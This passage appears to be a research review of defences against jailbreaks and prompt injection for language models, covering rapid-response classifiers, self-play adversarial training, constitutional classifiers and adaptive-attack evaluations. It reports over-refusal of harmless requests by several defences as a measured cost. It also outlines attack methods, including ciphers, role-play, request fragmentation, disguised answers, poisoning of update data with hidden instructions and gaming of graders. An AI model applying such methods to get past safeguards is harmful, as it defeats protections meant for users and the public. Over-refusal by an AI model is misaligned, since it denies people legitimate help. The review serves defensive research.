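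Safety Context Retrieval keeps a library of harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. The library starts with 50,000 plain requests. When the developer identifies a new jailbreak, an automated process applies it to more harmful requests and adds the results, with refusals, to the library. Chen and colleagues added 100 examples per attack. When a user sends a request, a search model finds the most similar entries, usually four. The system places them before the request with an instruction to answer safely, so that the chat model has examples of how to refuse the attack it is facing.

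Chen and colleagues tested three attacks that they treated as new. The table gives attack success rates, averaged over three small open models, for the method and for a defence that shows the model the same examples every time.

| Attack | No defence | Fixed examples | Safety Context Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into another language | 13.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Persuasion to adopt looser rules | 53.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
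| Request hidden in a harmless-looking task | 58.3% | 20.3% | 9.7% |

The method beat fixed examples on all three, but a fifth of the persuasion attacks still worked. On Alibaba's Qwen model, the success rate of those attacks fell only from 42.9% to 32.6%.

For the persuasion and hidden-request attacks, once the library held 8 to 16 examples of the attack, the search found the right kind nearly every time, even among 50,000 other entries. Retrieving two examples instead of four raised the average success rate of these attacks only from 16.2% to 18.5%. The weakness is more likely to be in the chat model than in the search, because the model may comply despite the examples, whereas a separate classifier that recognises the attack can block it.

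The defence had little effect on ordinary abilities. Average scores on a general knowledge test stayed at 63.3%, mathematics scores fell from 70.3% to 69.1%, and programming scores rose for one model and fell for another. These tests contain few requests that resemble attacks, so they provide only weak evidence about wrong refusals. The system needed almost twice as much memory, and its running time on the knowledge test rose from 49 to 81 seconds. Chen and colleagues consider these increases manageable. The search model accounts for most of the extra memory, so the relative increase would be smaller for a larger chat model.

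To reduce wrong refusals, *Membrane* (2026) stores a harmless counterpart with each attack pattern as an example of what to allow. On AgentHarm, a test of AI agents, it refused 7–14% of harmless tasks, compared with 28–53% for other defences that store past attacks and 73–85% for fixed classifiers. Refusing even 7% of ordinary requests would still drive users away from a public service.

### Noticing the first attack

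RapidResponseBench hands the defender a successful jailbreak of every kind at the start. A real developer has to find one first.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, tried to automate this step by flagging unfamiliar requests. They first showed that a version of Llama Guard caught 72% of plainly worded harmful requests, but only 50%, 20% and 12% of the same requests in three jailbreak formats. Their classifier uses its internal representation of the text to measure how far each request lies from its training examples, and flags those beyond a threshold. Developers can then train it on the flagged jailbreaks.

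In a test with ten kinds of jailbreak, the system flagged 95.5% of the jailbreak prompts, and 96.8% of the requests it flagged were jailbreaks. Yang and colleagues updated the classifier with one flagged prompt at a time. It reached its best detection rate after two prompts for the typical attack and after 38 for the slowest. Encoded requests and requests in a rare language were among the hardest. Performance on familiar requests barely changed.

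The accuracy of the flags is less impressive than it sounds, because about half of the test prompts were jailbreaks. The figures imply that the system flagged roughly 3.5% of the ordinary prompts. At that rate, a million ordinary requests would produce about 35,000 false alarms, which somebody would have to separate from the real attacks before each update. The learning experiment avoided this problem by using only jailbreaks that the system had flagged correctly, so it measured how fast the classifier learns once the developer has found and labelled the right examples.

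Other systems get their first examples from other sources. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) searches for new research papers on jailbreaks, weekly or monthly as the user chooses, and turns them into descriptions of attack strategies. It also keeps any jailbreak that its filter on requests missed but its filter on answers caught, though it can't learn this way from a jailbreak that both filters miss. Piet and colleagues retrained a detector every week on its own labels, which cut its false negative rate from 4% to 0.3%.

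Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response alone may be inadequate, even with quick detection, if a single answer can directly cause great harm. Rapid response is better suited to threats where the attacker needs a long series of answers. They also hope that most people who discover jailbreaks mean no harm but use methods similar to those of criminals, so that a developer would often see an attack before anyone misused it.

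### An updating classifier in live use

The most realistic evidence comes from Sangfor, a Chinese technology company that sells a classifier to businesses. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the system behind most of the classifier's updates since April 2026. Sangfor's security team confirms that the classifier is missing a new threat and collects at least 30 examples of it. Language models then write about 4,000 training texts, check them and select those that are difficult for the current classifier. The system trains a new classifier and tests it on the new threat and all earlier ones.

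A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. The same job used to take the team 40 to 90 hours. From April to June 2026, the company faced 15 new threats, and the system handled 14 without further help. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training text, because the models that write the examples are weak in such languages. The security team then took over.

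Half of the training texts in each round are harmless, and when the threat is a new jailbreak, they have the same form as the attacks. These harmless texts are a safeguard against over-blocking, which the WildChat comparison could not test and Sangfor's classifier clearly needed. Before the update on role-play attacks, the classifier caught 97% of them but also blocked 67% of harmless role-play, a problem that a developer measuring only missed attacks would not have noticed. After the update, it caught 98% of the attacks and blocked under 2% of harmless role-play.

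The updates also improved detection of attacks from outside the company. Ming and colleagues recreated three published attacks that used the same techniques as Sangfor's threats. They scored the classifier with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed attacks and wrongly blocked requests. Its scores rose from 71–82 with the first version to 92–97 with the last. As in RapidResponseBench, the attacks were new examples of techniques that the classifier had already learned.

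Ming and colleagues also ran AdaptiveGuard on six of Sangfor's threats. It came close on the three jailbreak techniques, but on two of the three new kinds of harmful content it flagged nothing as unusual, so it never updated. One of those two was false information about territory, written as ordinary text. A detector of unusual requests can't find harmful requests that look normal. Sangfor learns of most such gaps from its customers, and also searches for clusters of requests on subjects very different from those in its training data.

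The 16 to 24 hours begin only when the security team has a threat to confirm, so faster updates help most when developers already notice attacks quickly. In the earlier model of exposure, suppose two new attacks appear each month and the developer takes ten days to notice each one. Shortening the update from 65 hours to 20 would then reduce the share of time exposed only from about 57% to 51%. If the developer noticed each attack within a day, the same improvement would reduce that share from about 22% to under 12%.

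Waiting for 30 examples can also add to the delay. A popular jailbreak may produce that many within hours, but an attacker who uses a private one sparingly may never do so, and the security team would then have to find the technique some other way. Peng and colleagues' method can start from a single example, although they tested it on known attacks and had no customers whom a bad update could affect. The Sangfor system handles only single exchanges, so it can't yet learn from attacks that build up over a conversation.

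### Corrupting the updates

When a defence learns from observed attacks, attackers supply the examples it learns from. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows that they can exploit this by submitting jailbreaks designed to mislead the update. Anthropic has adopted rapid response in its deployed safeguards, so the weakness could matter in practice.

The submissions carry hidden instructions for the language model that writes the variants. Because the model writes several variants from each submission, one malicious submission can add several corrupted examples to the training data. With only 1% of the training data corrupted, Huang and colleagues could make the classifier either block up to 100% of harmless requests with a chosen feature, such as a particular format or a company's name, or miss up to 96% of harmful requests that contained a chosen signal. The classifier otherwise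 kept working, so routine tests might not reveal the damage.

Huang and colleagues tested their own copy of the method, using open classifiers, not a live service. A real attacker would also have to submit jailbreaks that pass as genuine, which could reveal a working technique. But 1% is easy to reach with a method whose main attraction is that it can learn from one example, because if a new kind of jailbreak has only one known user, that person supplies all the evidence about it.

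They tested two remedies:

- **Screening submissions.** A language model inspected each jailbreak before the expansion step. It missed about 10% of the corrupted ones and wrongly flagged about 4% of the clean ones. Attempts to clean the flagged jailbreaks often deleted everything or left traces of the hidden instructions. Discarding them is safer, but it could leave the developer without an example of a new attack.
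- **A more resistant variant writer.** Huang and colleagues replaced the variant-writing model with one trained to ignore hidden instructions. In the one case they tested, wrong blocking of the targeted subject fell from 98% to 0%.

The second result is encouraging, but the hidden instructions were fixed and handwritten. Other researchers have broken the same model with stronger methods, and Huang and colleagues expect automated attacks to succeed in this setting too.

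They conclude that a rapid response system can't combine fast adaptation, good generalisation and resistance to corrupted data. Their experiments don't establish this in general, and in one case their own second remedy restored resistance without slowing the update. Sangfor has a person confirm each threat, which slows it a little, and Ming and colleagues say they keep this step because it makes the system hard to corrupt. In *Membrane*'s tests, corrupting the stored examples changed the attack success rate by less than one percentage point. None of these results show how the defences would fare against an attacker who had studied them first. Huang and colleagues told the developers most likely to be affected before they published.

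### Attackers who respond to the update

Nearly all of these experiments used attacks that existed before the defence was updated. Data on attackers who could respond to an update are scarcer. In *What Victims Take Away*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) use data from Tensor Trust, an online game from 2023. Players wrote instructions for a language model that guarded a virtual bank account, tried to trick the models guarding other players' accounts, and could read every attack on their own account. The attacks were prompt injections rather than jailbreaks, but the game reproduces the contest between repairing defences and reusing attacks.

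Among players who returned within a week of a successful attack, 78% changed their instructions. Similar attacks then became 24.5 percentage points less successful against those players, relative to other defenders. The study grouped attacks by shared wording, so this figure measures protection against close copies, not against attackers who switched to another method. The players who chose to make changes may also have been more careful than the defenders they were compared with.

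Within a week, the victims had targeted someone else with 10% of the attacks that beat them, compared with 0.03% of similar attacks that were circulating but had never reached them. A working attack can therefore spread while its first target is still repairing the damage. Similarly, one company's fix may leave other companies' models open to the same attack.

Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how a rapid response system works may be able to design jailbreaks around it. Their altered attacks test a weaker form of this threat, because the alterations were fixed in advance and no attacker could see which ones the new classifier blocked. The protection would probably be weaker than the 93.6% fall suggests if an attacker could see which attacks were blocked and keep trying.

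## Experiments with defences trained before the attacks appear

A developer who wants a defence in place on the first day has no real attacks to train it on. Developers usually have language models write attacks instead, hoping these will resemble what real attackers try. A defence trained this way usually does well on attacks like those in its training data. To find out whether it is proactive, researchers have to test it on kinds of attack that were not in that data.

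Researchers call many tests "held-out" or "unseen", but how new the attacks are varies a lot. Some tests use new requests with a familiar technique, which is roughly what RapidResponseBench measured for reactive defences. Others use a technique with no counterpart in the training data, which is much closer to what a developer faces when a new jailbreak appears. Even in these tests, the researchers know the technique when they design the experiment.

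### Training on a fixed set of attacks

In the simplest form of adversarial training, a language model writes a large set of attacks, and the developer trains the target model on a mix of these attacks and harmless requests.

A model trained on a fixed set of attacks can overfit to them. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained models this way as a comparison for their own method in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. The models soon resisted nearly all the attacks they trained on, but did less well on others. On WildJailbreak, a benchmark of disguised harmful requests, the attack success rate against a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model fell only from 74.2% to 50.5%. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* similarly reports that training a model on successful red-team attacks did not reliably carry over to new settings, for example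 from ordinary text to computer code.

### Self-play

An attacker that keeps improving can supply harder examples as the defender learns. In Liu and colleagues' version, a single model plays both parts. As the attacker, it rewrites a plain request, which is harmful half the time, disguising harmful requests and making harmless ones look suspicious. As the defender, it then answers the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A separate judge model labels the result. The defender earns reward for safe answers, for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, and the attacker earns reward when the defender fails. Needless refusals count as failures, so the defender can't win by refusing everything.

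Liu and colleagues prove that every answer is safe if this game reaches a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. If some prompt still led to a harmful answer, the attacker would gain by using it, and the defender would then gain by refusing, so the game would not be at equilibrium. An answer counts as safe if the judge model rates it safe, and the proof assumes that the attacker can write any prompt. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium.

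On WildJailbreak, self-play reduced the success rate against the same Qwen model to 37.2%, compared with 50.5% after training on fixed attacks. The plain requests used in training came from the same collection as this benchmark, so it isn't a severe test. Liu and colleagues also tried three published attack methods that were not used in training, all of which adjust to the model under attack. The table gives success rates before and after self-play for three sizes of Qwen model.

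| Attack method | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated rewording of one prompt | 29.7% → 14.8% | 30.5% → 18.5% | 21.8% → 10.8% |
| Automated search for effective wording | 51.8% → 45.2% | 55.5% → 33.6% | 17.0% → 10.5% |
| Planned conversation over several turns | 88% → 62% | 88% → 80% | 76% → 66% |

Self-play helped in every case, so it gives some protection against attack methods that were not used in training. But the attacker in the game wrote only single prompts, and the protection for the two larger models was weakest against long conversations. An attacker willing to hold a conversation would still succeed most of the time.

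The range of attacks in the game may explain some of this. An attacker that Liu and colleagues trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. Even so, the attacks were only as varied as if the attacker had used fewer than five tactics equally often, out of a list of 35 that other researchers had compiled.

In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to extract starting techniques for their attacker from ten research papers on jailbreaks. The attacker, an open reasoning model, applied these techniques to harmful requests, studied its failures and tried again. The researchers trained the attacker on its successful attacks to make it better at attacking, and trained the defender to refuse them. The defender was a version of Meta's Llama that already had circuit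 breakers, a protection explained below.

Before the defender's first update, the trained attacker could get a harmful answer to 73% of requests, with eight attempts at each. After two rounds of training for both sides, it could do so for 7%. Fictional scenarios and role-play made up about a quarter of the successful attacks in the first round and under 5% in the second, when abstract technical language and indirect questions were the most common.

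These figures come from the attacker that wrote the defender's training data. Wang and colleagues also used attacks from outside the project, and one of them, a published method that adapts its prompt to the target, gave a very different picture:

| Defender | Success of its own attacker | Success of the outside attack |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73% | 100% |
| After one round | 4% | 96% |
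| After two rounds | 7% | 38% |

After one round, the defender stopped almost all attempts by the attacker it had trained with, but almost none from the outside attack. The first attacker's success rate rises slightly in the second round because that attacker had improved again. The outside attack's figures may be too high because they depend on a mechanical scoring rule. A language model that judged the results found that the original defender had resisted most of the attempts. Still, a developer who had looked only at the middle column would have greatly overestimated the protection from one round of training.

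OpenAI has tried self-play on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model whose training took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent main models. The attacker started as a copy of GPT-5.5. During an exercise, it could try a draft attack on the defender, read the response and revise the draft. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so OpenAI trained GPT-Red against a varied group of defenders. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

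The results for GPT-5.6 concern prompt injection, not jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks that seek forbidden content and on attacks over several turns. The results are still useful evidence about the method, because Wallace and colleagues took unusual care to test GPT-5.6 on attacks and tasks it had not seen in training. They trained it on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out of training one set of tasks from each area and all of agentic coding, in which a model works on software with access to files and tools.

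GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these held-out tests. It resisted 95.9% of attacks in which the injected text imitates the model's own reasoning, a type that GPT-Red had discovered and used heavily. The earlier GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of those. GPT-5.6's results on the two kinds of attack aren't strictly comparable, because Wallace and colleagues chose some of the held-out attacks for their strength. Still, the results suggest that the protection extends to new situations but is weaker there.

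In another test, GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 directly in scenarios from a public competition and succeeded in under 4% of attempts. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack that people had written for that competition, but those people had been attacking older models and could not adapt their attacks to the new one. Wallace and colleagues add that people may find classes of attack that GPT-Red would not. If so, GPT-5.6 would have had no training against them, and a test with GPT-Red would not reveal the weakness.

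### Changing the model's internal activity

Every method described so far depends on a person or a model writing attacks. Two methods from 2024 tried to avoid this by working on a model's internal representations, the patterns of activity inside the network while it processes text.

Zou and colleagues introduced circuit breakers, which train a model to move away from the internal patterns that normally accompany harmful answers. If a jailbreak gets the model to start such an answer, the text should break down before it becomes useful. Because the method targets the harmful answer rather than the wording of the request, it should in principle work against jailbreaks nobody has thought of yet.

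In latent adversarial training, an algorithm searches for small changes to a model's internal activity that would make the model behave badly, and the model learns to behave well despite them. The developer doesn't need to know which prompt could cause such a change. The method is close to the one researchers used for image classifiers, because internal activity, like an image but unlike text, can change by small amounts.

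Later tests found that circuit breakers and latent adversarial training both generalise unevenly. Wang and colleagues tried six published attacks on two models, each protected by one of these methods. Most of the attacks failed almost completely, but one that presents the request as a programming task succeeded 68.5% of the time against circuit breakers and 29% against latent adversarial training. They also trained their own attacker against the model with circuit breakers. It succeeded on 73% of requests to that model and 57% of requests to the other, which it had not been trained against.

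The side effects were also serious. Liu and colleagues applied both methods to two small chat models and measured how often each answered harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Latent adversarial training reduced this rate from 92.4% to 0.4% for a Llama model and from 94.8% to 55.2% for a Qwen model. Circuit breakers left the models useful but barely protected the Qwen model, reducing the success rate of disguised requests from 30.3% to 29.7%. Better settings might have improved these results, but a developer still can't assume that either method will transfer to a new model without careful adjustment.

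### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* moves the advance preparation out of the chat model and into separate classifiers. It begins with a constitution, a list in ordinary language of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the permitted list includes school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, and the forbidden list includes help with acquiring or purifying restricted substances. Language models turn the list into training data in four steps:

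1. A model without safety training writes requests that cover the permitted and forbidden categories.
2. It answers those requests, and another model removes any accidental refusals.
3. Automated tools vary the requests and answers by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak techniques, separately and in combination.
4. A model reads descriptions of known jailbreaks and invents further attacks, including very long ones and ones that develop over a conversation.

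Anthropic adds a large pool of harmless text and trains two classifiers on the combined data. One checks the request, and the other checks the answer while the main model is producing it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Users therefore don't have to wait for the system to check the finished text.

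Each classifier partly compensates for the other's weaknesses. An encoded answer could get past a classifier that checks only answers, as Glukhov and colleagues argued in theory, so the request classifier also learns to block attempts to set up a code. The permitted list gives the classifiers examples of harmless chemistry, without which they could easily learn to block the whole subject.

The main reason to expect the classifiers to work on new jailbreaks is that the constitution describes subjects rather than attacks. Instructions for making a weapon have much the same content however the user obtained them. In Anthropic's tests, answer classifiers detected unfamiliar attacks better than request classifiers did.

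Anthropic tested its classifiers on 5,681 jailbreak attempts, which it built from techniques and text transformations left out of the training data. Some were entirely new, and some targeted classifiers specifically. With ordinary safety training alone, 86% of the attempts succeeded, compared with 4.4% when the classifiers were added. Detection generally improved as Anthropic added more kinds of transformation to the training data, so guessing at a wider range of attacks seems to give better protection.

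This is one of the clearest demonstrations that a defence can stop techniques it has not trained on. However, the same company chose the training and testing techniques, and it set the blocking thresholds to catch as many attempts in its jailbreak collection as it could within limits on false positives. The attempts were also fixed in advance, so no attacker could learn from a failure.

The drawbacks were moderate. The classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. In a sample of 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's own service, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, an increase small enough to be due to chance. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. People who work in fields close to the forbidden subject are therefore likely to get most of the extra refusals, and the average over all users understates the effect on them.

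### People against the classifiers

Before those automated tests, Anthropic had paid people to attack an earlier prototype. It invited 405 participants and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to obtain answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 actively participated, and Anthropic estimates that they spent 4,720 hours on the attacks, with a likely range of 3,242 to 7,417.

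Anthropic counted an answer if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as answers from a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports met this standard for all ten questions, though nine met it for more than six. When Anthropic required about as much detail as the model without safeguards gave, no report met the standard for more than five questions.

Many of the best reports succeeded by exploiting the grading. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others obtained very long answers that happened to mention many of the expected points. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the grading was weaker than the classifiers. That may be right, but exploiting the grading also makes the reports an imperfect measure of how much dangerous help participants obtained.

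A more serious limitation is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for any company to sell it. The test showed that classifiers could withstand thousands of hours of attacks, but it did not show that a classifier with a usable refusal rate could do the same.

The software developer Simon Willison criticised the choice of a universal jailbreak as the goal, arguing that a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Anthropic chose this goal because it assumes that a novice needs many answers. Participants did find partial jailbreaks. In more than 30 reports, they got past the defences on the easiest question, compared with four for the hardest. An attacker who needed only the answer to the easiest question could have used one of these partial jailbreaks.

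In February 2025 Anthropic opened a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The web page that accompanies *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 339 people got past at least the first question, spending about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak. Another came close to a universal jailbreak, but had to supply parts of an answer and rework the method for some questions. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

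The challenge differed from real use in two ways that helped the attackers. They had an automated grader to show when an answer was detailed enough, which a real novice would find very hard to judge. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although on a live service it would have investigated suspicious accounts and updated them. The challenge was therefore a rare test of a proactive defence with no reactive help, and the defence lasted less than a week.

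The most successful techniques included ciphers, role-play, harmless substitutes for dangerous words, and prompt injection. These were all familiar kinds of attack, and the classifiers had been trained specifically to block coded communication. The participants succeeded by finding versions that the training examples didn't cover.

### A redesign after further attacks

Further testing at Anthropic found two families of attack that got past the first classifiers. In one, the attacker scatters pieces of a forbidden request through harmless material and has the model reassemble them. In the other, the attacker has the model disguise its answer so that it looks harmless to anyone who hasn't read the request.

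Such attacks make the model less capable. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the January 2026 paper on the successor system, reports that Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a difficult science test, but scored 49% and 32.3% under two attacks that combined both ideas. The attacker may therefore get poor instructions. Anthropic did not rely on this loss of capability, because the large difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a third that reduces capability less.

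Anthropic first replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. This makes a disguised answer much easier to recognise. Anthropic used the same kind of classifier it already used for requests and gave it no special training, so the improvement came from letting the classifier read more, not from examples of the new attacks. The change was reactive in origin, but it should make every attack of that family harder, including untried ones.

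The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the earlier pair. Anthropic reduced the compute needed by having a lightweight classifier screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to a more compute-intensive one. The first stage can raise many false alarms without causing refusals, because the second stage makes the decision. In the final system, the first stage is a probe on the main model's internal activity, and it passes on about 5.5% of traffic.

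Training a probe for this purpose raises a problem with labels. Each training exchange has one label, harmful or harmless, but the probe has to give a score after every token. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same innocent sentences and only one of them turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on the shared opening, although nothing harmful has happened yet. Anthropic's solution is to average the probe's scores over the latest 16 tokens and give position t in the text the weight

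w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z_s / τ)

Here z_t is the averaged score at position t, the sum runs over all positions s, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. In a harmful exchange, most of the weight falls on the highest-scoring passages, so the probe can give a harmless opening a low score without penalty. In a harmless exchange, any passage with a high score gets a large weight and a large penalty, which discourages false alarms.

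The probe also made different mistakes from the ordinary classifier, so the second stage combines their scores. On a collection of past jailbreak attempts, the combination did much better than either alone, which partly addresses NIST's concern about layers that fail on the same inputs. The people who wrote these attempts had contributed nothing to the training data, but their techniques may still have been familiar, so this is a weaker test against new techniques than the 5,681 attempts described above.

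Anthropic then had people attack each version of the system. It counted a high-risk vulnerability when a single attack got the system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
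| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is large and clear, but the gain in security is less certain because so few vulnerabilities were found. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. If vulnerabilities occurred independently, there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none at that rate. The time needed to find an attack also suggests an improvement. Four attacks on the first generation got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work each. The only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours, and nobody found one on the final system in about 1,700 hours.

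Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the new system adds about 1% to the computation required and reduces refusals by 87%. The 87% figure compares the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points measured in 2025. Anthropic also rebuilt the first-generation system for the new experiments, where it refused only 0.073%. Compared with that rate, the reduction is about a third.

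The paid participants found no attack that made the two-stage system answer every question. Experts outside that programme found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. The next section covers attackers with that kind of skill and time.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

A developer can also try to make jailbreaks less useful by filtering dangerous information out of the training data. This doesn't depend on predicting any jailbreak, since no wording can extract knowledge that the model lacks.

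Filtering training data is especially attractive for models with published weights, because anyone who downloads such a model can run it without classifiers and train its refusals away. Tests of filtering should therefore check whether someone can restore the missing knowledge by further training.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) compared models of 6.9 billion parameters trained from scratch with and without filtering out text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, far more than models that relied on protections added after the main training, and filtering did not harm their unrelated abilities. But they could still use dangerous information in the prompt. A filtered model with a search engine may still need classifiers, because the search engine can find what the filter removed.

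*Constitutional Classifiers* points out that filtering is also inflexible, and that methods for removing dangerous material from a trained model often leave some of it behind.

The most prominent commercial example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese developer Moonshot announced in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot reduced the model's offensive cyber abilities and described it as its most capable open-weight model of that size. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking data before releasing the weights. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%.

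The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33% on the same test. Although the removal lowered K3.1 Pro's score by 9.5 points, the model Moonshot released still scored 48 points higher than K3 and was much more capable at hacking. The comparison with *Deep Ignorance* is also loose. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its post-training. Removing data at that stage would leave whatever K3 had already learned about hacking from its original training text.

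The test score measures what the model can do when asked, without any attempt to restore the missing skill. FAR.AI, a research organisation, has since tested the released model's safeguards, and a later section covers the results.

Hacking may also be harder to filter out than biological weapons. A developer can remove much of the specialised literature on dangerous pathogens and still have a good general assistant. But finding and exploiting software flaws draws on the same understanding of code that makes a model useful to programmers, and developers of coding models are unlikely to remove that.

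## Tests in which the attacker adapts to the defence

Many of the success rates reported so far come from fixed collections of attacks whose writers knew nothing about the defence being tested. A defence that scores well on such a collection may still fail against other attacks, and an attacker who knows how the defence works can deliberately choose those other attacks.

An attacker who knows that a filter blocks strings of meaningless characters, for example, will write in ordinary sentences instead. Cryptographers have planned for such attackers since the nineteenth century by assuming that the enemy knows how a system works. Under the same assumption, a good test result for a jailbreak defence is convincing only if the testers tried hard to break that particular defence.

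### The precedent in image classification

Researchers first learned this with image classifiers. The usual attack calculates the gradient, which describes how each small change to an image would affect the classifier's answer, and follows it step by step towards a mistake. By 2018, many new defences seemed to stop this attack.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Seven made the gradient useless to attackers, for example by altering each image at random before classifying it. The classifier still made the same kinds of mistake, so an attacker only needed another way to find them. Athalye and colleagues estimated the missing gradients and broke six of these defences completely and the seventh partly. The remaining two used adversarial training, and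 one still classified 47% of the attacked images correctly.

Researchers then began to test their defences more carefully. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gave a checklist of common flaws and warned that a completely ineffective defence could probably satisfy every item. The share of new defences whose designers tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

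In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past all thirteen of the recent defences they chose, using simpler attacks than the designers had tried. The designers had often reused an adaptive attack built for a different defence. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks could not be automated because each one needs tuning to its target. Designers also have less reason than outsiders to keep attacking their own defences, even though they know them best.

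### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that researchers forgot these lessons when they turned to language models. Most of them tested new defences on fixed collections of prompts, or with general-purpose attack programs that they had not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose twelve published defences of four types:

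- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the text that the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted material, and RPO adds an instruction that its designers optimised against known jailbreaks.
- Circuit breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate detectors.
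- Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. Data Sentinel tests whether a model can still repeat a secret word after reading a suspicious text. MELON runs a task a second time without the user's request and looks for actions that happen anyway.

The researchers attacked these defences using gradients, reinforcement learning, human red-teaming and automated search, in which a language model kept revising the most promising attempts. For each defence, they picked the methods they thought most likely to work. They set no meaningful limit on computing power, and checked the successes by hand because attackers can also fool automated judges.

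Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the defences. On HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, it reached 98% for RPO and 100% for circuit breakers. The attack on StruQ succeeded in every case, and the rate for MetaSecAlign rose from a reported 2% to 96%. Against MELON on one model, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95% of the time when the attacker knew how it worked.

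Nasr and colleagues tested seven of the defences on the same tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection against AI agents, so the results can be compared directly. The table shows how often AgentDojo's fixed attack and the search each succeeded, and how many ordinary tasks the agent completed.

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
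|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, but the search broke the undefended model in three-quarters of the scenarios. A tester who used only the fixed attack would have judged that model perfectly secure.

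PIGuard held up best on Gemini, but with PIGuard the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. The results on GPT-5 Mini are also less one-sided than the paper's headline claim, since Spotlighting reduced the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would overcome GPT-5 Mini too, which may be true, but they didn't test it.

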